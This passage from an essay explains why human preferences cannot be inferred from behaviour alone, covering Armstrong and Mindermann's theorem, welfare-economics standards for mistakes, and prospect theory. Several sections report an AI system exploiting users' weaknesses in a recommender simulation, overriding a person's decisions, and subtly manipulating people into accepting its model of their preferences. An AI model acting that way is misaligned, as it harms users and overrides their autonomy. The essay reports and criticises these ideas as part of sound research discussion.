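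A model can fit someone's behaviour well without showing which acts are mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the standard noisy model can reproduce any policy that gives every available act some chance of being chosen. The calculation always returns a reward function, but that function may not be the person's own if they don't decide in the way the model assumes.

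### How much a wrong guess can cost

The *regret* of an assistant's policy is the value the person loses compared with the best policy the assistant could have followed. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a bound on regret that Armstrong and Mindermann carry over to this problem:

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

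Here π is the assistant's own policy. Whatever the assistant does, it can't rule out a reward function under which its behaviour is at least half as bad as the worst possible behaviour under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that if R is a candidate, 1 − R is too. Suppose the assistant acts for t steps and earns a total of G under R. It then earns t − G under the mirror image. Let M be the most it could have earned under R and m the least. The most it could have earned under the mirror image is then t − m. Its regret is M − G under R and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the mirror image. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the assistant does, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the bound. With the thirty drinks, M is 30 and m is 0,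 and the best protection against the worse case is to toss a coin, which gives a regret of about 15 under either reward function.

Everitt and colleagues describe a robot whose reward signal may be faulty. Standing in the shower short-circuits the robot's sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot could bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the shower reading or the cake reading is the faulty one. A faulty sensor comes between the true reward and the reading, just as a planner comes between a person's values and their acts. One referee for the 2018 conference version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper thought the two problems were so similar that this part of the paper added little.

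Other researchers have since found the same limit of one-half. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that can occupy either of two states and doesn't know which one has value. The agent can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to a personal archive. Suppose two possible people would leave identical archives but want different actions. A procedure that reads the archive selects the two actions with probabilities that add up to at most one. It is therefore right at most half the time for at least one of these people, and adding more entries of the same kind doesn't help.

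These are worst cases. An assistant that is 99% sure the person likes tea expects to lose very little by serving it. But to reach 99%, the assistant has to work out how probable the tea-drinking is for a given reward function. That depends on how probable each planner is, and the record of tea-drinking doesn't supply those probabilities.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When many theories fit the data, scientists prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The usual formal version measures an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule tends to favour the indifferent planner, even though it looks contrived.

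Suppose the shortest program for any compatible pair of planner and reward function is a million bits long. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward function turns it into a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn that into a program for a degenerate pair. The indifferent planner ignores the reward and returns the policy, so its reward function can be zero everywhere. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest reward, and its reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. If these additions take at most 200 bits for either pair, each degenerate pair is at most 1,000,200 bits long, close to the minimum for any compatible pair.

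Negating both the planner p and the reward function R adds even less to the length of the description. The planner −p flips the sign of whatever reward function it receives and then does what p would do. The two minus signs cancel, so (−p)(−R) = p(R). For any sensible account of a person, there is therefore another of almost the same length that fits the same behaviour, in which they want the exact opposite and reliably fail to get it.

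The steps of the argument are not equally secure:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Every reward function is compatible with every policy | Proved |
| The three degenerate pairs are compatible with the policy | Proved |
| Some reward function makes any assistant at least half as bad as the worst case | Proved, if every reward function is still a candidate |
| The degenerate pairs are among the simplest compatible pairs | Proved for a "reasonable" programming language |
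| Negating both parts hardly changes the complexity | Proved for a "reasonable" programming language |
| The pair that people would endorse is clearly more complex than the simplest ones | Argued, and stated as a conjecture |

A "reasonable" language is one that can express the operations above in short programs. Some languages can't, such as one designed so that the program "0" outputs the right pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. No settled definition excludes such languages, though ordinary programming languages handle minus signs and searches for the largest value easily.

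Pairs that are all "among the simplest" can still differ greatly in probability. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less likely. If the pair that people would endorse were the shortest, it could still be much more probable than the others, so the conjecture matters a great deal.

Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim by listing what the endorsed pair would have to contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an example of *anchoring*. A full account of mistakes would have to specify the size of this effect, including why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle questions on which people's judgements differ. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour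 in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to some gambling puzzles are rational, sometimes changing their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have looked for thousands of years for a simple rule that separates values from errors, without finding one.

None of this quite establishes the conjecture. The endorsed pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, since human behaviour is complicated too. If brains contain something like values and something like a planner, the shortest program for the policy might run through both, and the degenerate pairs would just be that program with a wrapper around it. The long failure to find the right pair shows that it is hard to find, but not that its description is long. A referee of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper also wanted more rigorous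 support for this step, but their reply persuaded the referee to raise the paper's score. Another referee complained that the paper included no experiments with humans.

The extra minus signs in the negated pair are not a reliable objection to it, because the sensible account may need a minus sign too. For example, if a person avoids pain, the sensible account gives them a reward function of minus pain, while the negated pair's reward function is pain.

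The rule still fails under other measures of simplicity. Counting running time penalises the greedy pair, because its planner has to run the whole policy once for each available act, but the indifferent pair takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest could still meet the requirement.

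Physical theories can also be impossible to tell apart by observation, but the choice between them then has no practical effect. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could refute the angels in favour of Einstein, but an engineer can believe either theory because both give the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also give the same predictions, yet an assistant will act very differently depending on which one it uses.

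Christiano had different reasons for thinking that the easy problem would stay open. Human decisions come from interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, and it isn't clear that there is a good answer to what a "perfect" version of a person would do. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which nobody wants an assistant to promote. He expected a model of how people depart from their goals to be at least as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour. Progress in cognitive science might provide an answer, but he thought it more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't depend on any of this and would apply even to a creature with definite values.

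### What has to come from outside

Choosing between the pairs requires more than the record and a preference for short explanations. It also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, which is a premise about what counts as a mistake or a value, such as "People are at least weakly rational." Observed behaviour cannot supply this premise. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

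Asking the person doesn't solve this problem, because a complete policy already includes everything the person would say, and people have reasons for what they say. If Bob the smoker complains to his doctor about his habit, a compatible pair can explain the complaint as a way of pleasing the doctor. Armstrong (2020) makes the same point about written evidence in *Learning human preferences*. Even if an observer added Wikipedia and the whole of psychology to the record, one of the simplest explanations would still be that people are always rational and use words strategically, as a dishonest politician does in a speech.

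Speech helps to tell mistakes from preferences if the observer treats it as more than another kind of behaviour. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests assuming that people's words and actions mostly reflect the same values, with rules for when they don't. A reader of Armstrong's essay proposed comparing people's actions with the actions they approve of. The same preferences should underlie both, so any difference should come from bias. For example, people discount the future less in what they approve of than in what they do. This comparison could reduce the assumptions needed, but the observer would still have to decide whether to trust the actions or the approval, and would miss any bias that affected both equally.

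Brain data is a more serious challenge, because the theorem concerns only what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls with a very strong hand against an unusually confident opponent. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, judge from his confidence that he will win, and want to flatter him by losing. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call.

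If the player were a computer program, someone could tell the two versions apart by reading the code. One version would estimate the chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above half, and the other would estimate it from the opponent's behaviour and call if it was below half. This works only if the variables labelled "cards" and "opponent's behaviour" represent what their names suggest, and the circuits in a brain have no labels. Brain scans might well rule out pairs that behaviour can't, but a neuroscientist who called one circuit "what she wants" and another "a bad habit" would be applying a standard that didn't come from the scan.

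### Why people agree about one another's mistakes

People judge which acts are mistakes all the time, and they often agree. If a man pushes for a minute at a door marked "pull", people conclude that he has made a mistake, not that he enjoys pushing doors. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and didn't come from observation.

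Readers of *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggested where these assumptions might come from. People may be born with them. They may also understand others by simulating them on a very similar brain, which would explain why they find it harder to infer the goals of someone whose brain works unusually. One reader doubted that there was anything to explain, and suspected that there was no relevant difference between a business owner who maximises profit and one who perversely fails to maximise losses. That is right if the only task is to forecast what the owners will do. But if each owner hires a highly competent assistant to pursue their supposed goal, the business whose owner supposedly wants losses will go bankrupt.

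*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as a norm that people learn from their society. People would then agree about errors because they have learned the same norm, which fits the differences between American and Indian explanations. The theory would also explain how people acquire the assumptions they use to identify errors, since a child who is corrected observes behaviour and also hears it judged. But it holds that people construct their preferences as they go, from memory, social context and their sense of who they are, so there may be no fixed reward function for an assistant to find. The paper invokes Occam's razor, arguing that its theory needs fewer assumptions than theories in which people maximise utility. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a reason for caution about this argument, because the simplest theory that reproduces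 behaviour may not distinguish mistakes from preferences, as an assistant needs to do.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the shared assumptions are right. A comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares two inferences an AI system might make. The first is that someone who drinks a lot of coffee doesn't really want it and just can't wake up without it. The second is that people want heroin, since those who try it behave as if they do, and that everyone who has never tried it is making a mistake. Both fit the behaviour, but almost everybody rejects the second based on their views about addiction and wellbeing.

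### How much does an observer have to assume?

Weak assumptions about people rule out only some of the pairs. If we assume that people are at least weakly rational, we can rule out the anti-greedy pair but not the greedy one, in which the person never errs. If we also assume that people sometimes make mistakes, we can rule out the greedy pair, but not a patchwork in which the person is perfectly rational on weekdays and indifferent at weekends.

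*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines what an observer can infer about the preferences of a person who is still learning. It first assumes only that the person has "no regret", meaning roughly that their average loss compared with the best choices shrinks towards zero over time. In general, the observer can then identify the person's preferred act in each situation and nothing else about their preferences. For example, the observer could learn that the person likes tea best, but not whether they prefer coffee to water. Under the much stronger assumption that the person is Boltzmann-rational, the error in the estimated rewards has a guaranteed limit that depends on how often the person visited each situation. The paper notes that this assumption doesn't reflect the limits of human reasoning, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know the exact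 value of every option.

An experiment with language models shows how hard it is to check whether inferred preferences are correct. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models personas with intended preferences, such as a certain degree of altruism or concern for the environment, and then inferred preferences from how the models played games. Estimating preferences and decision errors together generally predicted new choices better than assuming that the models acted optimally on the intended preferences. It also did better than estimating preferences alone. But the inferred preferences differed from the intended ones. Perhaps the models had not fully adopted their personas, or perhaps the method counted some of their errors as preferences. The method could predict accurately in either case, and for a human there would be no list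 of intended preferences to compare with the inferred ones.

Armstrong's 2020 essay describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, programmers label a few examples, such as "anchoring, in this case, is a bias", and the system generalises well enough to recognise what people mean by a preference. It can then use psychology papers and novels as information about preferences, rather than just as more behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic one, the categories are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring, he argues, is formally very close to a matter of taste and looks nothing like hindsight bias or racial bias. The system would then sort the labelled cases correctly but misclassify others. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, just as it wouldn't help an image classifier trained on wrong labels. The post *other versions of no free lunch in value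 learning* guesses that a few assumptions will probably be enough, though more are needed than some optimists believe. It also warns that programmers who "correct an error" in such a system are often adding their own preferences.

Chatbots have made the optimistic possibility look more plausible, since they can readily identify the bias in a story about a bad decision. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because developers train chatbots on text full of human verdicts about mistakes, and then on human judgements of their answers. A model that predicts which choices people would call mistakes is still a predictive model, and somebody has to decide that an assistant should act on those verdicts.

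### The danger of learning how people go wrong

If an assistant had the right assumptions, it might learn both what a person values and how they err. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that this knowledge would itself be a hazard. A system that knows only what people value has to offer them something they value to achieve its goal, whereas one that knows only their weaknesses can achieve it by exploiting them.

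They simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features related to what users enjoy, such as genre and story, and five that are tricks, such as cliffhangers. Users differ in their tastes and in their susceptibility to each trick. The chance that a user finishes a video is exp(−d² − e²), where d is the distance between the video and the user's tastes and e is the distance between its tricks and the user's susceptibilities. The user's benefit is 10 − 100d², compared with 0 for doing something else, so it depends only on how well the video matches their tastes.

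A system that knew both users' tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them about 2.4 points a day worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the video each user would like best got them to finish only about 46%, but left them about 3 points better off. Systems that began with partial knowledge became more like the first system as they learned. Of these, the one that began knowing only tastes did the least harm, but its recommendations got worse for users as it discovered their weaknesses.

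The simulation uses invented formulas, and the harm comes from combining knowledge of users' weaknesses with a bad objective. A system whose objective was to benefit users could know all their weaknesses and never exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is better for a system to learn values directly than to learn biases and work back to values. That advice is difficult to follow when the evidence is behaviour, because an observer needs a theory of people's errors to infer their values from what they do.

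Even a system that served a person's preferences perfectly could have a reason to take control away from them. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that can change how a person behaves, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to coercive brain surgery. If the person is less than fully rational, the system can raise their reward by replacing their way of deciding with a better one. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone as putting them in a situation where their own behaviour leads to high regret. The definition has no natural baseline, so a system that merely fails to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. They acknowledge that their formalism doesn't yet capture self-determination. For example, a tea drinker might well prefer to keep choosing their own drink, even if an assistant would choose better.

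## By what standard can a choice be called a mistake?

Welfare economists, who assess whether policies make people better off, faced this question before AI assistants existed. For more than half a century they mostly judged what was good for people by what they chose (revealed preference). Then experiments showed that choices change for reasons that seem to have nothing to do with people's interests. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses one in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and said at what prices they would sell it. Students in both groups could leave with the same things, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first group valued the mug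 too little or the second too much.

Calling a choice a mistake requires a normative assumption that behaviour can't supply, so someone has to supply it. The main proposed standards are whether the person misunderstood the choice, whether their choices conflict, what they would choose after full reflection, and what they want to want.

### Misunderstanding the choice

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, describe the best possible decision as the solution to

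max over x in X of u(F(· | x, I))

X is the set of available actions, and I is the person's information. F gives the probabilities of the consequences of taking action x, and u ranks those prospects by the person's own objectives. Real people can fall short of this standard in several ways.

| Failure | What goes wrong | With the nightly takeaway |
|---|---|---|
| Characterization | The person sees options Z instead of X, or expects consequences G instead of F | They forget the lasagne in the freezer, or think that cooking takes two hours |
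| Judgment | They pursue an objective v instead of u | They give taste more weight than their true objectives would |
| Optimization | They fail to find or choose the best option | They look only at the first restaurant in the app |

Bernheim and colleagues prefer the word "improvable" to "mistaken". A choice is improvable if somebody with the same information, full knowledge of the person's objectives and a perfect ability to optimise would choose differently. This includes every mistake, but also some choices that are not mistakes. Someone who reorders last night's dish to avoid reading menus may be making sensible use of limited attention, even if an assistant could read all the menus and find them something better. Much of what people want from an assistant is probably help with choices like this, which it can give without judging that they made a mistake.

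A flaw in how someone decides also doesn't prove they chose the wrong thing. The person who believes dinner takes two hours to cook might learn it takes twenty minutes and order the takeaway anyway.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever establish a failure of judgment. Take the claim that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. A critic could show that these people care about health but don't think about it when they buy a drink, that they have false beliefs about the risks, or that they don't understand what the risks mean for the length and quality of their lives. All of these are characterization failures. If someone knows every consequence and still thinks the drink is worth it, the critic has no more facts with which to show that this judgment is mistaken.

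To apply this standard, an assistant has to find out what the person believes, which it can often do by asking. The remedy is mild, since the assistant can correct a false belief and leave the decision to the person. But the assistant has to guess in advance which facts matter, and a person can pass a test of understanding and still choose wrongly. In experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, such tests missed a substantial share of objectively wrong choices. The researchers worry more, however, about an adviser overruling a choice that was fine.

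The standard does little to show whether Bob's smoking is a mistake if he knows exactly what cigarettes do to him, because a test of his beliefs would find no errors.

### Choices that conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without any account of a person's underlying preferences. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d), where X is again the set of options and d is an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an adviser should ignore, such as the order of items on a menu. One way to tell an ancillary condition from a feature of an option is to ask whether it keeps its meaning when someone else chooses. If an adviser picks a red or green car for somebody, the colour is the same as if that person had picked it, so colour is a feature of the car. The moment when the person decides doesn't keep its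 meaning when the adviser chooses instead, so it is an ancillary condition.

The *welfare-relevant domain*, G, is the set of choice situations from which the adviser takes guidance. Within it, x ranks above y if the person never chooses y when x is available:

x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

C(X, d) is whatever the person is willing to choose from the set of options X under condition d. Suppose the assistant has asked someone about dinner on different days, sometimes in the morning and sometimes at seven in the evening.

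| Options | Choice in the morning | Choice at seven |
|---|---|---|
| Cook or takeaway | Cook | Takeaway |
| Cook or cereal | Cook | Cook |
| Takeaway or cereal | Takeaway | Takeaway |
| Cook, takeaway or cereal | Cook | Takeaway |

The person never chooses cereal when anything else is available, so cooking and takeaway both rank above it. They sometimes cook when they could order and sometimes order when they could cook, so neither ranks above the other. An assistant could steer them away from cereal, but it would have no grounds for favoring cooking over takeaway.

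The ranking P* can leave some pairs of options unranked, but it has no cycles. If a ranked above b, b above c and c above a, the person could never choose anything from a menu of all three, because every option would have another ranked above it. For any choice in the domain, nothing else on the menu ranks above the option the person picks. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* makes more comparisons than any other criterion with this property.

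Bernheim and Rangel's formula can still leave two plans unranked when one is worth much more than the other. Suppose someone discounts everything after today by an extra factor of 0.95, on top of ordinary discounting, which is a milder version of Alice's tendency to put things off. Two plans each give this person a single benefit thirty days from now. The formula implies that one plan ranks above the other only if its benefit is worth more than four times as much, because a long series of decisions, each with its own temptation, could lead the person to the smaller benefit.

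No choice in the domain counts as a mistake, so identifying mistakes requires removing choices from the domain. Bernheim and Rangel would remove choices made when a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning led the person to misperceive the options. They call such a choice a mistake if the person's other choices contradict it. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that traffic comes from the right. They wait when they notice the traffic, so stepping out was a mistake.

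This gives a partial answer about Bob. In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel drew on neuroscience to argue that repeated use of an addictive drug disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user meets cues associated with the drug. They would ignore choices made near those cues and look at others, such as commitments made in advance. If Bob buys cigarettes whenever he passes a tobacconist but signs up for treatment at home, the purchases are mistakes. But if he refuses treatment both near cigarettes and away from them, his choices don't conflict, so the standard doesn't identify any of them as a mistake.

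It is also hard to justify removing choices when the person understood the options. In the morning the person chooses cooking over takeaway, and at seven in the evening they choose takeaway, so the ranking depends on which choices are removed. Some people trust a decision made away from temptation, while others think that only a hungry person appreciates what dinner is worth. Letting the person decide which of their choices should count doesn't help much, because they would have to decide about tonight's dinner in advance, and the dispute is about whether to trust decisions made in advance. Their decision would also be one more choice, and giving it special authority would take another decision.

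An assistant that used this standard would have to see the person choose among the same options under different conditions. Phone records might show this, but they would rarely show what the person was attending to. Bernheim and Rangel allow paternalism when nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as in severe dementia. An adviser could then substitute the choices of similar people who can decide well. An assistant with millions of users could do that easily, which is a good reason to set strict limits on when it may.

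### What a better-informed person would choose

Another standard compares what people choose with what they would choose under better conditions. Infante and colleagues recount how Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use it to justify "nudges", such as putting fruit at the front of a cafeteria counter. Sunstein and Thaler point to decisions that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. They want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

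The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives this approach a more careful basis. He defines preferring x to y as ranking x above y after considering everything one thinks relevant to their value. A preference is then a kind of judgement, so it can be wrong. Hausman denies that satisfying preferences is what makes a life go well, because people act on false beliefs and sometimes knowingly sacrifice their own interests. He treats preferences only as evidence of welfare, and as good evidence when they are self-interested, well informed and free of flaws such as inattention, inertia and addiction. When they aren't, he recommends "purifying" them by working out what the person would prefer without the flaws.

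*The Econ within or the Econ above* discusses Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health but occasionally binges on sugar and regrets it right afterwards. Everyone, including her, knows that the binges are bad for her. Hausman thinks it is fairly uncontroversial that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational.

On Hausman's account, giving most of your savings to a sick friend may be bad for you, and your preference for doing so is not evidence against this, but you haven't necessarily made a mistake. An assistant that promotes welfare might discourage the gift, while one that promotes the person's aims would help transfer the money.

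Infante and colleagues test the full-information standard by imagining SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and every published fact, but is otherwise like an ordinary man called Joe. In the cafeteria, Joe takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front. SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could know all this without having settled which matters more, and he feels the same pull as Joe towards whatever is in front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by giving in to it. If somebody insisted that a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner could invent one, but it would be a stretch to say that Joe had held it all along.

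The example is artificial, but a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe found the same thing with real snacks. Workers chose a snack to receive a week later, and they picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. They already knew what apples and Mars bars taste like and that they get hungry in the afternoon, so it is hard to think of a fact that would have led them to the right answer.

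An assistant can't observe what its user would choose if fully informed. It can partly test this by giving the user the relevant facts and a few days to think, then seeing whether they change their mind and stick with the new choice. Beyond that, it has to predict what the user would say, and the prediction could never be shown to be wrong. This standard leaves more room for paternalism than the others do, because an adviser can override what someone actually says by appealing to what they would have said if fully informed, and the person's own objection doesn't settle the matter.

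### Preferences about preferences

Some of the evidence that a choice is a mistake comes from the person's preferences about their own preferences. If Bob wishes he didn't want to smoke, an assistant that acted on that wish would be siding with Bob against one of his own desires.

In 2019 Armstrong proposed a procedure for combining such wishes with everything else a person wants. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI system does most of the inference, but humans must supply the right assumptions. The main one, which Armstrong acknowledges is normative, is his definition of preferences as comparisons people make in their own mental models, usually between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor.

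The system would elicit these comparisons with brief hypothetical questions, because long questions can create the preferences they are supposed to reveal. It would then weight each comparison by how strongly the person feels it, group similar ones together, extend them to new situations and add them up. Preferences about preferences would raise or lower the weights of the ones they concern. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* summarises this as working down from the highest level and updating the procedure after each level.

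Suppose someone's liking for takeaways has a weight of 5 and their liking for cooking has a weight of 4. They also want to be the sort of person who cooks. If that wish raises the weight for cooking by half, cooking wins by 6 to 5. If it raises the weight by only a tenth, takeaways win by 5 to 4.4. Armstrong intends the procedure to work like this, so that a vague wish to conform to some ideal doesn't override a strong love for a particular person. But somebody has to decide how much such a wish changes the weight, and in this case that decision determines which option wins.

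The procedure would remove wants that depend on false beliefs. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the system would keep happiness and respect as goals and steer him toward other ways of achieving them. The procedure would not remove cruelty or selfishness unless he wanted to be rid of them.

A person's wishes about their own desires aren't always wiser than the desires. A person might wish that they didn't enjoy reality television only because their friends sneer at it. Preferences can also be hard to extend to new situations. A preference for "natural" food has no obvious meaning when every crop is genetically modified, and deciding what it should mean looks more like philosophy than statistics. Armstrong hopes that the many arbitrary decisions won't matter much, as long as the result avoids disasters.

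To do this, an assistant would need access to people's thoughts, through honest answers or, eventually, brain scans. The procedure is also less respectful of people than it first appears. Armstrong expects that people will tend to reject what a machine tells them about their real preferences simply because a machine is telling them. He suggests involving them in building the result, or, if the result seems safe enough, that the system might subtly manipulate them towards accepting it. Manipulated agreement would no longer be evidence that the system had got their preferences right.

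### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues object to purifying preferences. They argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, the shell distorts them, and the economist's job is to work out what those preferences are. Psychologists have studied the supposed distortions in detail, but Infante and colleagues find no psychological account of how the inner agent reasons. As they note, Daniel Kahneman had already pointed out that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as irrational ones do.

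Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner agent can be identified with the slow, deliberate part of the mind. They argue that deliberation evolved later than the automatic processes and seems mainly to support them, so there is little reason to expect it to produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

They don't deny that people make mistakes. Some energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, and customers confused by the tariffs often fail to pick the cheapest. These options can be ranked by price, regardless of how anyone perceives them, but cake and fruit have no similar ranking. This distinction is useful for an assistant, which could switch a willing customer to a cheaper tariff without any theory of how the customer's mind works. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly, within AI research, against treating preferences as the basis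 of human decisions and values.

Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent, because we can know that the woman who regrets her binges would choose fruit if she were rational, and we needn't suppose that some part of her has already chosen it. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) accept that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

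*The Econ within or the Econ above* develops Hausman's reply. It treats rationality as a relation among a person's attitudes, whatever process produced them. The woman intends to stay healthy and believes both that this requires choosing fruit and that the choice is up to her. Consistency then requires her to intend to choose fruit. Her purified preferences are the ones she would have if she were fully consistent but otherwise as similar as possible to how she is now.

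This does remove the inner agent, but consistency can be restored in more than one way. The woman would be just as consistent if she kept the cake and gave up her intention to stay healthy. Having her give up the cake instead means deciding that her health matters more to her, which is what the method was supposed to find out. The paper recognises that several repairs might be equally small, and draws on Hausman's view of preferences as evidence of welfare to help with this. That brings in widely shared beliefs about what is good for people, such as the belief that health is good for them. I find it hard to see how an assistant could avoid relying on some beliefs of that kind, but an assistant that relies on them is no longer going only by the person's own standards.

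The critique of preference purification applies less obviously to Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which refers only to choices and works whatever process produces them. Infante and colleagues still count it as close to purification, because it discards choices made when the person's reasoning was impaired. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that the criterion survives the critique, and that the critique therefore gives too little reason to adopt anything more radical. The criterion's drawback is that its ranking of options is incomplete. If a person's choices vary with the context, an adviser can't both treat their ranking as the same in every context and defer to every choice they make. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* sorts the rival theories by which of these two principles they use to infer what people want.

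Infante and colleagues also suggest a more modest use of purified preferences. An economist mapping unemployment has to record one home for each job seeker, including those with two homes or none, and so makes some arbitrary decisions. A doctor acting for an unconscious patient might likewise resolve inconsistencies in the patient's survey answers to get a usable ranking. Infante and colleagues don't object to this, provided that nobody claims the patient had that ranking all along. An assistant could treat preferences about dinner the same way. It may need a single ranking to act on, but it shouldn't tell people that it has discovered what they really want.

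### Widening opportunity

Sugden's own alternative does not try to rank outcomes for people. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden suspects that the failures of rational choice theory are systemic, and that the best explanations of human decisions may not need the concept of coherent preferences. Sugden's *opportunity criterion* holds that it is in each person's interest to have more opportunity rather than less, whether or not their choices are consistent. *Opportunity as mutual advantage* (Sugden 2010) describes people as "responsible rather than rational agents". On this view, someone can choose cake on Monday and fruit on Tuesday for no particular reason, and both choices are theirs to make.

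The argument depends on whom the adviser is working for. A benevolent planner wants to know what is good for people, and can't learn that from a list of their opportunities. But if citizens are the employers and officials are their agents, the citizens might know that their choices vary with the context and still want their agents to respect those choices. An assistant is much more like an agent than a planner. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden defends the claim that opportunity comes before welfare, and before particular ingredients of welfare such as health.

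This standard is the least paternalistic and the easiest to apply. The assistant needs to know which options are open to the person and whether its actions add or remove any, but it never has to call anything a mistake. It would keep both the recipe and the takeaway available and leave Bob free to buy his cigarettes.

Sugden's criterion is harder to apply when people want fewer options. The owner of the smart pantry, for example, preferred not to have a large bag of Doritos available. The criterion can allow for this by also counting the power to restrict one's own later choices as an opportunity. But if the owner rules out the large bag in the morning and asks for it at midnight, the assistant must again decide which of their two choices to follow. There is also no simple way to apply the criterion when a change adds some options and removes others.

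*Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction that takes too little from psychology, and approaches it from self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation. The cafeteria example shows why more psychology might matter. Moving the cake to the back of the counter takes away no one's opportunities, but Joe will now eat fruit. Similarly, an assistant that lists two hundred restaurants and a recipe has to put one of them at the top of the screen, which may affect what the user chooses.

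## What would an assistant that believed prospect theory advise?

The way an assistant presents a risk can also change whether someone takes it. The best-known account of choices under risk is prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman first published in 1979. Researchers now mostly use the revised version from *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). Tversky and Kahneman call it "a descriptive, not a normative, theory", meaning that it is meant to predict what people choose, not to prescribe what they should choose. An assistant that believed the theory would still have to decide which of the predicted choices reflect preferences it should help people act on and which are mistakes.

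### The 1992 formulas

Economists usually apply expected utility to a person's total wealth after each outcome. In prospect theory people instead value gains and losses from a *reference point*, which is often what they have now. The *value function* v gives the worth of a gain or loss of x dollars:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent is below 1, so each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, and $200 is worth about 1.84 times as much as $100. The 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, meaning that losing $100 counts 2.25 times as much as winning $100.

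People then multiply each value by a decision weight, which differs from the probability. The *weighting function* is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With the figure for losses, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.04, a 10% chance 0.17, a 50% chance 0.45 and a 90% chance 0.77. People give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones.

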